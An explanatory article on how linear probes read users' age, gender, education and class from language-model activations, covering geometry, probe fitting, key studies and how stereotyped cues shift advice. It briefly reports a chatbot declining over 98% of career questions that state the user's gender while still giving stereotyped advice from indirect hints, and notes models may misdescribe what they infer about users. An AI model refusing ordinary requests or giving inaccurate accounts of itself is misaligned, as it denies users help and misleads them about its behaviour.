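# Using high-dimensional geometry to read what language models represent about people

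## How a conversation becomes points in a high-dimensional space

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into lists of numbers and computes with them. Each list gives the coordinates of a point. Two numbers locate a point on a map, three locate a point in a room, and 5,120 locate a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the ordinary rules for distance and angle still apply there. Researchers search it for information about the person typing. They might look for a direction along which conversations with older users lie further out than conversations with younger ones, or compare the distances between points from different groups of people. Whatever the numbers encode about the person is the *user model*.

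Three questions about user models are easy to confuse. The first is whether a researcher can read an attribute, such as age or education, from the numbers. The second is whether the numbers hold anything beyond what the wording of the conversation reveals. The third is whether the chatbot's replies depend on this information, which needs separate evidence because a chatbot might hold the information without using it.

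### From a message to an activation

Suppose a user types "What should I wear to a formal dinner?" Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. The table doesn't change after training, so at this stage the list for "wear" is the same in every conversation.

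Forty layers then revise the lists. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions. The list at "wear" can take in information from "What", "should" and "I", and from every earlier message in the conversation, but not from later tokens. A small network then processes the list at each position separately. Each of these two steps computes 5,120 new numbers and adds them to the existing ones, so a running total builds up at every position across the layers. This design is called a transformer, and the running total is its *residual stream*. The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, selects the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

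A message of ten tokens thus produces 400 activations, ten at each of forty layers, and each is a point in a 5,120-dimensional *activation space*. Researchers study the last token's activations most. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can depend on the whole conversation.

There is no reason to expect the 2,317th number to stand for the user's age. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble the coordinates of the residual stream with an invertible transformation, undo the scrambling in the weights that read from it, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, so researchers look for meaning in directions that combine all of them.

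### Directions, cosines and projections

Three dimensions are enough to show the operations, using an activation x = (2, 1, 2) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). By the Pythagorean theorem, x has length 3 and v has length 1. The *dot product* multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.0. Since v has length 1, this number is how far x extends along v. The *projection* of x onto v is the point closest to x on the line through the origin and v, here 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine*, 2.0 / (3 × 1) = 0.67, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (*orthogonal* vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

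Suppose that v tracks how formal a message is. A second activation y = (2, −1, 2) has the same length as x, but its dot product with v is only 0.4, so it counts as less formal. Adding 3v to y gives (3.8, 1.4, 2), which raises the dot product to 3.4. Researchers *steer* a model by making this kind of change to its activations while it runs, then observe how the output changes. Several directions together span a *subspace*. For example, v and w = (0, 0, 1) span a plane, and the projection of x onto that plane is (1.2, 1.6, 2). To find a v that tracks a real attribute of a user, researchers train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, on labelled conversations.

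Activations can be compared by distance or by angle, and the choice affects the result. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) notes that residual stream vectors grow longer with depth because each layer adds to them. Distance mixes that growth with differences in content, while cosine similarity, which measures only angle, is unaffected by it.

### What thousands of dimensions change

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper can meet at any angle, but in 5,120 dimensions nearly every random pair is close to perpendicular. If both arrows have length 1 and we rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the second arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's 5,120 coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/5,120. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of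 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives the same argument in symbols. The standard deviation is 0.58 for d = 3 and 0.014 for d = 5,120.

A space of d dimensions holds only d exactly perpendicular directions, but many more fit if small overlaps are allowed. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, proves that the share of all directions whose cosine with a given one is at least ε cannot exceed exp(−dε²/2). Counting the opposite side as well doubles this, so the chance that a random pair has a cosine larger than ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). With d = 5,120 and ε = 0.1, that is 2·exp(−25.6), or about 1.5 in 100 billion. N directions drawn at random form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected number of pairs with a cosine above 0.1 in size stays below one until N reaches about 362,000. If the expected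 number is below one, at least some draws must contain no such pair. So roughly 360,000 directions, seventy times the number of dimensions, fit with every pairwise cosine below 0.1 in size.

The same calculation for three Llama models shows how steeply the number rises:

| Model | Numbers per activation (d) | Standard deviation of a chance cosine | Random directions that fit with all cosines below 0.1 in size |
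|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 0.018 | about 2,200 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 5,120 | 0.014 | about 360,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.011 | about 780 million |

These figures are sensitive to the tolerance. At ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees only 25 randomly drawn directions for the 13B model, whereas one could deliberately choose 5,120 that are exactly perpendicular.

Because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, even a small cosine can be statistically significant. A cosine of 0.05 would mean nothing in three dimensions, but in 5,120 dimensions it is 3.6 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would rarely produce it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) therefore treats any cosine above 2/√d as above the baseline, where d is the number of dimensions. The overlap is still small, since two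 directions with a cosine of 0.05 share only 0.25% of their squared length.

The baseline also assumes that activations are spread evenly across all directions, but real ones are not. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of the models in the cross-modal study, two randomly chosen text activations have an average cosine of 0.75. Because the activations all point in a similar direction, every pair would look significantly related under the 1/√d rule. The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation first. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) adds a stricter check for differences between paired texts, which randomly flips the sign of each difference, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this 1,000 times. The flips preserve the uneven shape of the space and remove only the consistent direction being tested, so the results show which values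 to expect by chance in that space.

### More concepts than dimensions

A model with 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, but people talk about far more concepts than that. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept also shifts the readings for others a little, which is called interference.

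Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Overlap between rare features rarely causes interference because they seldom occur together. Applying these results to chatbots is an extrapolation, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over.

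The reading for one concept is its own strength plus interference from every other concept present. Each of those concepts adds its strength times the overlap between its direction and the direction being read. Suppose twenty other concepts are present at full strength. If the directions are random in 5,120 dimensions, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.014 × √20, or 0.06. If all twenty overlaps were 0.1 with the same sign, the error would be 2.0, twice the signal.

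In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions this requires. If at most k of m concepts are present at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough to read each one with a dot product, and nearly that many are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. More elaborate decoding would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

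Their analysis also distinguishes a vector that reads an attribute well from the vector along which the model represents it. The two can differ, though both are often called "directions." Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, since its dot products with the two are 1 and 0, but it does not point along (1, 0). This difference matters when someone tries to steer with a vector trained for reading.

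### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that a concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. An activation is then a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. Transformers can easily use this format because they consist largely of operations that multiply and add.

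Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, that some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a concept without a direction is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts, and specifying whether the concept is merely readable or whether the model's output depends on it.

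A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. For a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The choice of layer also matters. Most studies find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, but the mathematical arguments that such directions exist cover only the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

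The main qualification is that some concepts lie along a curve, or more generally a *manifold*, rather than a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually complete example: how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters have passed since the last break. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in a six-dimensional subspace. Yet a straight-line fit predicts the count from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 where 1 would be perfect, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a concept lies along one direction.

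They argue that a curve keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts apart, whereas a straight line with 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors at one end or gaps too small to distinguish reliably amid noise. The curve also lets the model rotate its representation of the character count to align with that of the line width, which is how it detects that the end of the line is near. Replacing the activation in just those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

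Age is an ordered quantity too, so a linear probe can read it well without showing whether its representation is straight or curved. The shape matters most for steering. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that a straight push can carry an activation off the curve into regions where the model's output becomes incoherent. Recent statements of the hypothesis allow for curved representations. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sums of nearly perpendicular pieces, only some of which are straight.

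Directions can also change their meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers scored as true. They then fitted a direction that "opposite day" did not reverse, but role-play conversations still reversed it for questions on the topic of the role-play, though not for general science questions. The study did not look at users' attributes, but it gives a reason to distrust a direction fitted on short chats when it is applied to a long one.

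### From word directions to a model of the user

Before chatbots existed, researchers had found directions for social categories in the *word embeddings* used by earlier language software, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if a single direction led from male to female. The pattern was not consistent across analogies. Lee and colleagues recall that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, trace the idea through Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 work on gender to a 2019 study by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, which recovered social class from differences between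 word vectors.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found axes of the same kind in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. They built each of 32 axes, such as soft–hard, from ten pairs of opposites, and placed 360 words along them. The correlations between these positions and the ratings of American survey respondents were above 0.8 for the best axes and above 0.3 for the worst. The axes were not perpendicular, and pushing a word along one also shifted the model's ratings of that word on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. This suggests that the overlap between axes partly reflects associations that people also hold, and is not only the unwanted by-product of crowding that superposition describes.

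Those axes locate words. Finding a direction for the *user* is a further step, because the user is usually the person who wrote the text rather than a word in it. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that step as a conjecture in *The System Model and the User Model*. Their example was a conversation in Portuguese, where speakers generally have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms with a user who wanted help picking clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned that she might wear a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network contained a feature for the user's gender and that the mention of a dress had changed it. They conceded that the behaviour alone proves little, since even a giant table of word statistics could produce it, and called their argument "tentative and untested". Their proposed user model was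 broader than a *theory of mind*, an estimate of what someone believes or feels. It would include facts such as age and nationality, and perhaps a judgement of the user. They wanted chatbots to display it on a dashboard.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested the conjecture with probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B. In a lecture that October, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) raised the rival explanation that any such test must address: "A world model or a word model?" The mention of a dress might change the reply through a representation of the user, or the word "dress" might directly make feminine word endings more likely.

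A user model in this sense is different from the "memory" that some chatbot products offer. Product memory consists of text notes, for instance that the user has two children, which the product saves and inserts into later conversations. A person can in principle read, correct or delete these notes. The user model is a pattern in the activations that the language model computes from the text in its context, and it isn't stored in a file that the user could open. A saved note can affect the user model because it changes the activations, as any other text would. Switching memory off removes that source of information, but the language model can still infer things about the user from the current conversation.

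When someone asks a chatbot what it has assumed about them, its answer is more output, not the user model itself. Chen and colleagues studied activations partly because language models often give convincing but wrong explanations of their own replies. A chatbot could deny having any view of a user's income even when a probe can read one from its activations. It could also offer a guess that it formed only because the user asked.

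## Training a linear probe to read a user attribute

To train a linear probe, researchers start with conversations where they know the attribute, such as whether the user is over 64. They run each conversation through the model and save the activation at one layer and one token. For Llama-2-Chat-13B, this gives a table in which each row holds the 5,120 numbers from one conversation and its label. They fit a classifier to most of the rows and test it on the rest. To read the attribute from a new conversation, they apply the classifier to the activation at the same layer and token.

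Probes usually read the activations at the last token, but researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they fit a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores. The highest score slightly overstates how well the probe works if the same test conversations were used to choose the layer. Many studies use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, fits a probe to four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for testing.

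### The logistic probe

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies the activation x by a vector of weights θ, one weight per dimension, and turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ⟨x, θ⟩ is the dot product. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The activations that score 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to θ, the direction that the probe yields.

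Fitting means choosing θ to minimise a total cost. With y = 1 for conversations that have the attribute and y = 0 for the others, the cost is

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖θ‖²

Each conversation adds a loss to the sum, and the loss is larger when the probe assigns a lower probability to the correct label. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The last term is L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of θ, and λ sets its strength.

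The penalty matters because there are often fewer conversations than dimensions. With 2,000 conversations and 5,120 weights, some θ will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even after random shuffling. Once θ fits perfectly, scaling it up always lowers the loss further, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. Because a probe can fit even shuffled labels, we have to use its score on the test conversations, not the training ones, to judge whether it can read the attribute.

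The right value of λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance per dimension within a group of texts was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A λ that dominates the fit in the Llama model would therefore have almost no effect in the Gemma model. A common remedy is to rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

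A logistic probe distinguishes two classes, but age may have four categories. The *one-versus-rest* scheme trains four probes, each separating one category from the other three. Since each probe has its own θ, the four probabilities need not add up to 1. For example, a conversation might get 0.05 for child, 0.10 for adolescent, 0.70 for adult and 0.55 for older adult. The probability for adult is the highest, so the prediction is "adult".

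### A toy example in three dimensions

Suppose that every activation has three numbers. All conversations share (0, 0, 1), an older user adds (2, 0, 0), and formal writing adds (4, 4, 0). Four training conversations then look like this:

- younger user, casual: (0, 0, 1)
- younger user, formal: (4, 4, 1)
- older user, casual: (2, 0, 1)
- older user, formal: (6, 4, 1)

Age changes only the first coordinate, but that coordinate alone can't separate the younger users from the older ones, because formality changes it twice as much as age does. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the logistic probe's direction approaches that of θ = (1, −1, −1). This θ gives both younger users a score of −1 and both older users a score of 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Making θ four times as long doesn't move the boundary, but it changes the probabilities to 0.02 and 0.98. Because the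 penalty limits the length of θ, a probe's confidence depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

The second weight is as large as the first, although the second coordinate carries no information about age. That coordinate indicates how formal the writing is, and the probe uses it to subtract the effect of formality. The third weight, on the coordinate that never varies, places the boundary midway between the groups. A large weight therefore does not mean that the model stores age in the corresponding coordinate.

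A new conversation with activation (2.5, 1, 1) scores 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe gives a probability of 0.62 that the user is older.

### Subtracting one average from another

A simpler way to get a direction, which needs no fitting, is to subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe, and others call it the difference of means. In the example, the older users average (4, 2, 1) and the younger ones (2, 2, 1), so the difference is (2, 0, 0), which is exactly what being older adds to an activation.

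The subtraction recovers the right vector only because formal writing is equally common in both groups. If all the older users had written formally and all the younger ones casually, the difference would have been (6, 4, 0), which is mostly formality. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute avoids this problem, because whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction.

The mean difference classifies these users poorly. Along (1, 0, 0), the younger users score 0 and 4 and the older users score 2 and 6, so a boundary at the midpoint, 3, misclassifies half of them. It also classifies the new conversation, which scores 2.5, as younger, although the logistic probe classified it as older.

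Marks and Tegmark describe the general case, in which a second feature varies within both groups and its direction is not perpendicular to the one of interest. Logistic regression then tilts away from the direction of interest to avoid interference from the second feature. When the two groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives the ideal logistic direction as Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations spread within a group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which members of the same group differ a lot. Logistic regression and the difference of means give the same direction if the spread is equal in all directions, or if the difference of means lies along one of the principal axes of the spread. Otherwise the directions differ, but the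 angle between them is always less than 90 degrees.

With fewer conversations than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix, and by varying λ they get a whole family of directions running from the adjusted one to the plain mean difference. In the toy example the family has a simple form, (4 + λ, −4, 0), here rescaled so that the first entry is 1:

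| λ | Direction | Younger, casual | Younger, formal | Older, casual | Older, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | (1, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| very large | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The groups separate cleanly until λ reaches 4, where a younger and an older user get the same score. The logistic probe's L2 penalty has a similar effect. When the groups are the same size, a very heavy penalty turns the probe's direction into the mean difference.

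In real models, the mean difference and the adjusted direction can differ widely. Sadeghi and Becker read truthfulness and sentiment from three chat models and rated each direction by how often it scored a random text with the property above a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best adjusted directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted both kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would obey the operator's instructions or the user's. Both separated the two outcomes, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.069 in size.

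The mean difference may still be the better choice for some purposes, such as steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions best suited to steering were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The mean difference may also be more stable than logistic weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on separate halves of a set of topics and measured their agreement. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.79 for mean differences and 0.33 for logistic weights. However, this comparison is biased towards the mean difference because the study chose its layers to maximise the agreement of mean differences.

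A model can also encode an attribute in more places than the one a successful probe finds. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used logistic regression to read gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older Google language model. The part of the space it picked out held all the readable information about gender, but when they removed that part, a new classifier could still read gender from what was left. "The gender direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction that one method found in one dataset.

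### How Chen and colleagues built their probes

In 2024 Chen and colleagues wanted to train probes on real conversations with known users but found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each. For a male user, they prompted the model to write a conversation between a man and an AI assistant and added the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

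The researchers then had GPT-4 infer the attribute from each conversation and compared its answer with the assigned label. GPT-4 also looked for correlations with attributes that nobody had assigned, such as a surplus of men among users shopping for luxury cars, and reported them in at most 1.3% of cases. The label comparison failed for education because GPT-4 could not determine the level unless the user stated it.

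Chen and colleagues trained logistic probes, with L2 regularisation and the one-versus-rest scheme, on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. They fitted two sets that differ only in the token whose activation they use. For the *reading probes*, they appended an unfinished chatbot message to the conversation, "I think the {attribute} of this user is", and took the activation at its last token. For the *control probes*, which they meant for steering, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

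| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | GPT-4 agreed with the label | Best reading accuracy | Best control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child (under 13), adolescent (13–17), adult (18–64), older adult (over 64) | 4,000 | 88% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | male, female | 2,400 | 93% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | not reported | 0.96 | 0.93 |
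| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The largest of the four training sets, for education, has 3,600 conversations, which is fewer than the 5,120 dimensions, so the probes can only be judged by their test scores. Those scores are high, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that a classifier given only the wording of the conversations does about as well as the reading probes.

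Reading accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. That inference is weaker than it looks, because accuracy would rise whether attention brought in an estimate of the user's age or just traces of words that hint at it. The appended sentence is the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so its last token contains no information about the user at the start of the network, and attention has to add that information layer by layer.

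How probe accuracy varies across layers depends on the set-up. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on a 28-layer Llama model identified a prompt's gender-associated dialect with an accuracy of 0.99, and the gender of the name signed at the end with an accuracy of 0.72. Both accuracies peaked at layer 5.

### What the choices build in

The appended sentence prompts the model to name the attribute, so at the word "is" the model is already predicting a word like "male" or "female". A high score there shows that the model can estimate the attribute when prompted, but not whether it had formed an estimate beforehand. The control probes are better evidence on this point. They are only two or three points less accurate, a gap of about 14 of the 480 test conversations for gender, so most of the information was readable without the prompt.

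Fixed categories limit what a probe can measure. Users aged 17 and 18 fall into different groups, while users aged 18 and 64 share one, and the one-versus-rest scheme ignores the order of the groups. Chen and colleagues originally included non-binary users but dropped the category because both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers had numerous problems, including confusion of non-binary identity with sexual orientation. They point out that the separate male and female probes can still both score low or both score high, but this is a side effect of the scheme, and nobody has tested whether such scores correspond to how non-binary users write.

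The use of invented users probably matters most, because a model told to make a conversation reflect the user's gender will make that gender obvious, which real people asking about a spreadsheet seldom do. Llama-2-Chat also wrote some of the conversations used to probe its own activations, so the probes may partly recover its own clichés. There may be a similar problem in the age results. The probe matched the assigned label 98% of the time and GPT-4 only 88%, mostly because GPT-4 placed users in a neighbouring age group. The probe had the advantage of training on thousands of conversations from the same source, and may have learned the boundary between child and adolescent used there.

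Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, raise the related objection that in Chen and colleagues' data, the attribute appears mostly through the stereotypes of the model that generated the text. A probe trained on such data can't show how stereotypes affect the user model, because it has learned to identify the attribute partly by those stereotypes.

### Later recipes

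To fix this, they trained the probes on plain statements. In their templates, users either introduce themselves with a line such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old" or give no personal information. The training text contains only these introductions, followed by the same appended sentence that Chen and colleagues used. The new probes also cover race, and their categories again include non-binary but no longer include a middle level of socioeconomic status. Each probe has a "no information" class, so it no longer has to assign a demographic group to a user who has revealed nothing. Accuracy reached 100% in all three models tested. This is unsurprising when the text states the answer, but the resulting probes have a clear meaning, and researchers can then apply them to conversations that contain only a hobby or a favourite food.

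Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, also trained on explicit disclosure, but did more to rule out shortcuts. Each of their 2,500 prompts mentions someone else with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe that only detects the word "rich" will fail. Another 500 prompts are factual questions and coding tasks with no disclosure. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten languages, read the last token of the prompt without appending a sentence, and chose the layer by cross-validation. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in the smallest. The categories were cruder, however: male or female, Black or White, rich or poor.

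In a 2025 workshop paper, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues extend their original work. They report directions for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots, using protocols meant to handle confounding variables.

All of these probes learned from text that a researcher or a model had invented. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on conversations between real people and chatbots, using participants' self-reported attributes. One of the two collections holds 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people, or about 22 each. If one person's conversations appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by identifying the person instead of the attribute. The researchers therefore kept all of a participant's conversations on the same side of the split.

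The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but only slightly. For Gemma 3 12B on that collection, the macro F1 score generally stayed below 0.3. This score runs from 0 to 1, combines missed cases with false alarms, and weights rare and common groups equally, so it isn't directly comparable to an accuracy of 0.98. The conversations were also hard to classify because three quarters of them began with an opening the organisers supplied, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry, which gives little information about the user. Even so, the gap from the synthetic results is large, which suggests that much of the early accuracy came from users written to be recognisable.

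## Which cues move the model's estimate of the user

Few people state their gender or income at the start of a chat, but they give cues such as a name, a job, a request for the cheapest option or an emoji. To find out which cues matter, researchers can train a probe on users who state their attributes and apply it to users who only hint at them, or they can edit one feature of a message and measure how much the probe's output changes.

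### Names, jobs and tastes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted their probes to explicit statements in four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. Before turning to hints, they tested the probes on less direct statements. Performance stayed high when users wrote "as a father" or "as a mother", and in harder cases where users also described other people, such as a pregnant user who describes a poor Black man giving up his seat for her. It fell only slightly over five or more further turns of conversation.

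The test of names used the 50 most common first names for each gender and the 50 most common last names among Black and among White Americans, with 25 messages for each name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the probes separated male from female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and Black from White last names with an AUC of 0.984. The AUC for gender is the share of female–male pairs in which the female name scores as more female. It could be just as high even if Connor and Molly both scored as male, as long as Molly scored as less male.

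They compared the probe's readings for 50 jobs with official US statistics. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the jobs are in the same order in both.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender readings follow the workforce closely. The class readings follow wages much less well. In Qwen, they account for only about 16% of the variation in wage ranks (0.396 squared). The messages also contained more than a job title. "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children" mentions cooking and children, so the reading may partly reflect the tasks.

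The third set of cues came from the 2019 study by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, from vehicles to music, on scales of gender, race and class. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti kept the pairs of items that the respondents rated clearly differently and counted how often a probe ordered each pair the way the respondents had. For GPT-OSS, the order matched on 80.3% of pairs for gender and race and 68.3% for class, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

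Agreement varied widely around those averages. On class, GPT-OSS ordered 88.9% of vehicle pairs as people did, but only 51.2% of clothing pairs and 52.6% of music pairs, which is no better than guessing. Magistral reached 82.9% on the same clothes and OLMo 89.5% on the same music. Each category is also small; seven vehicles, for example, make at most 21 pairs. Some of GPT-OSS's rankings were also odd. It ranked nurse as the most female of eleven jobs, as expected, but banker as the most male, ahead of plumber and carpenter. An SUV indicated a richer user than a limousine did, and bluegrass was next to hip hop at the Black end of the music list.

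Stereotyped cues can outweigh what users say about themselves. In controlled conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues found in *Reading Between the Prompts* that for some groups the stereotyped inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity.

### Training text and career advice

OLMo's developers publish its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look there for the source of these associations. They searched a sample of 10 billion tokens for the same jobs and sports, drew a thousand snippets for each, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing the job or playing the sport. The share of women in the snippets correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. The other three models showed a similar pattern when compared with Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on.

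We would expect this correlation if models learn associations from text, but it doesn't prove that they do. A stricter test would be to train two models on texts with different gender balances and compare their readings. The labels are also less independent than they seem, because GPT-5 often assigned them from a first name alone.

To test whether such associations affect the advice users get, the researchers asked for career advice on 200 pairs of jobs, each pairing a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one. They asked each question five times. In one condition, the user stated a gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?" In the other, the system prompt contained a saved memory that the user did a certain sport, chosen because it scored as male or female on the probes.

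The paper reports tests of GPT-OSS and GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's weights, so the GPT-5 results cover only its behaviour. The percentage reported for GPT-5's job advice was 82.7% with a male-associated sport in memory and 62.5% with a female-associated sport, each with a margin of 5.3 points. The paper defines these percentages in two ways. In the main text, they are the share of answers that recommended the stereotypically male job, so the gap between the two groups is 20 points. In the figure's caption, they are the share of answers that were stereotypical for the user's inferred gender. By that definition, users with female-associated sports got the female job 62.5% of the time and the male job 37.5% of the time, so the gap is 45 points. The sport pushed the advice in the stereotyped direction under both definitions, but the effect is about twice as large under the caption's,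 and it is unclear which is correct.

When a request stated the user's gender, as in "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. It still gave stereotyped advice when a sport hinted at the user's gender, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call an "alignment gap". The refusals left them without GPT-5 results for stated gender, so they used GPT-OSS's results, 68.1% and 61.8%, for the comparison. Their claim that a hint works as strongly as a statement therefore rests partly on comparing two models.

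In a simpler test, only a first name was stored, and GPT-OSS was asked to suggest a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names as for male-sounding ones, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding names.

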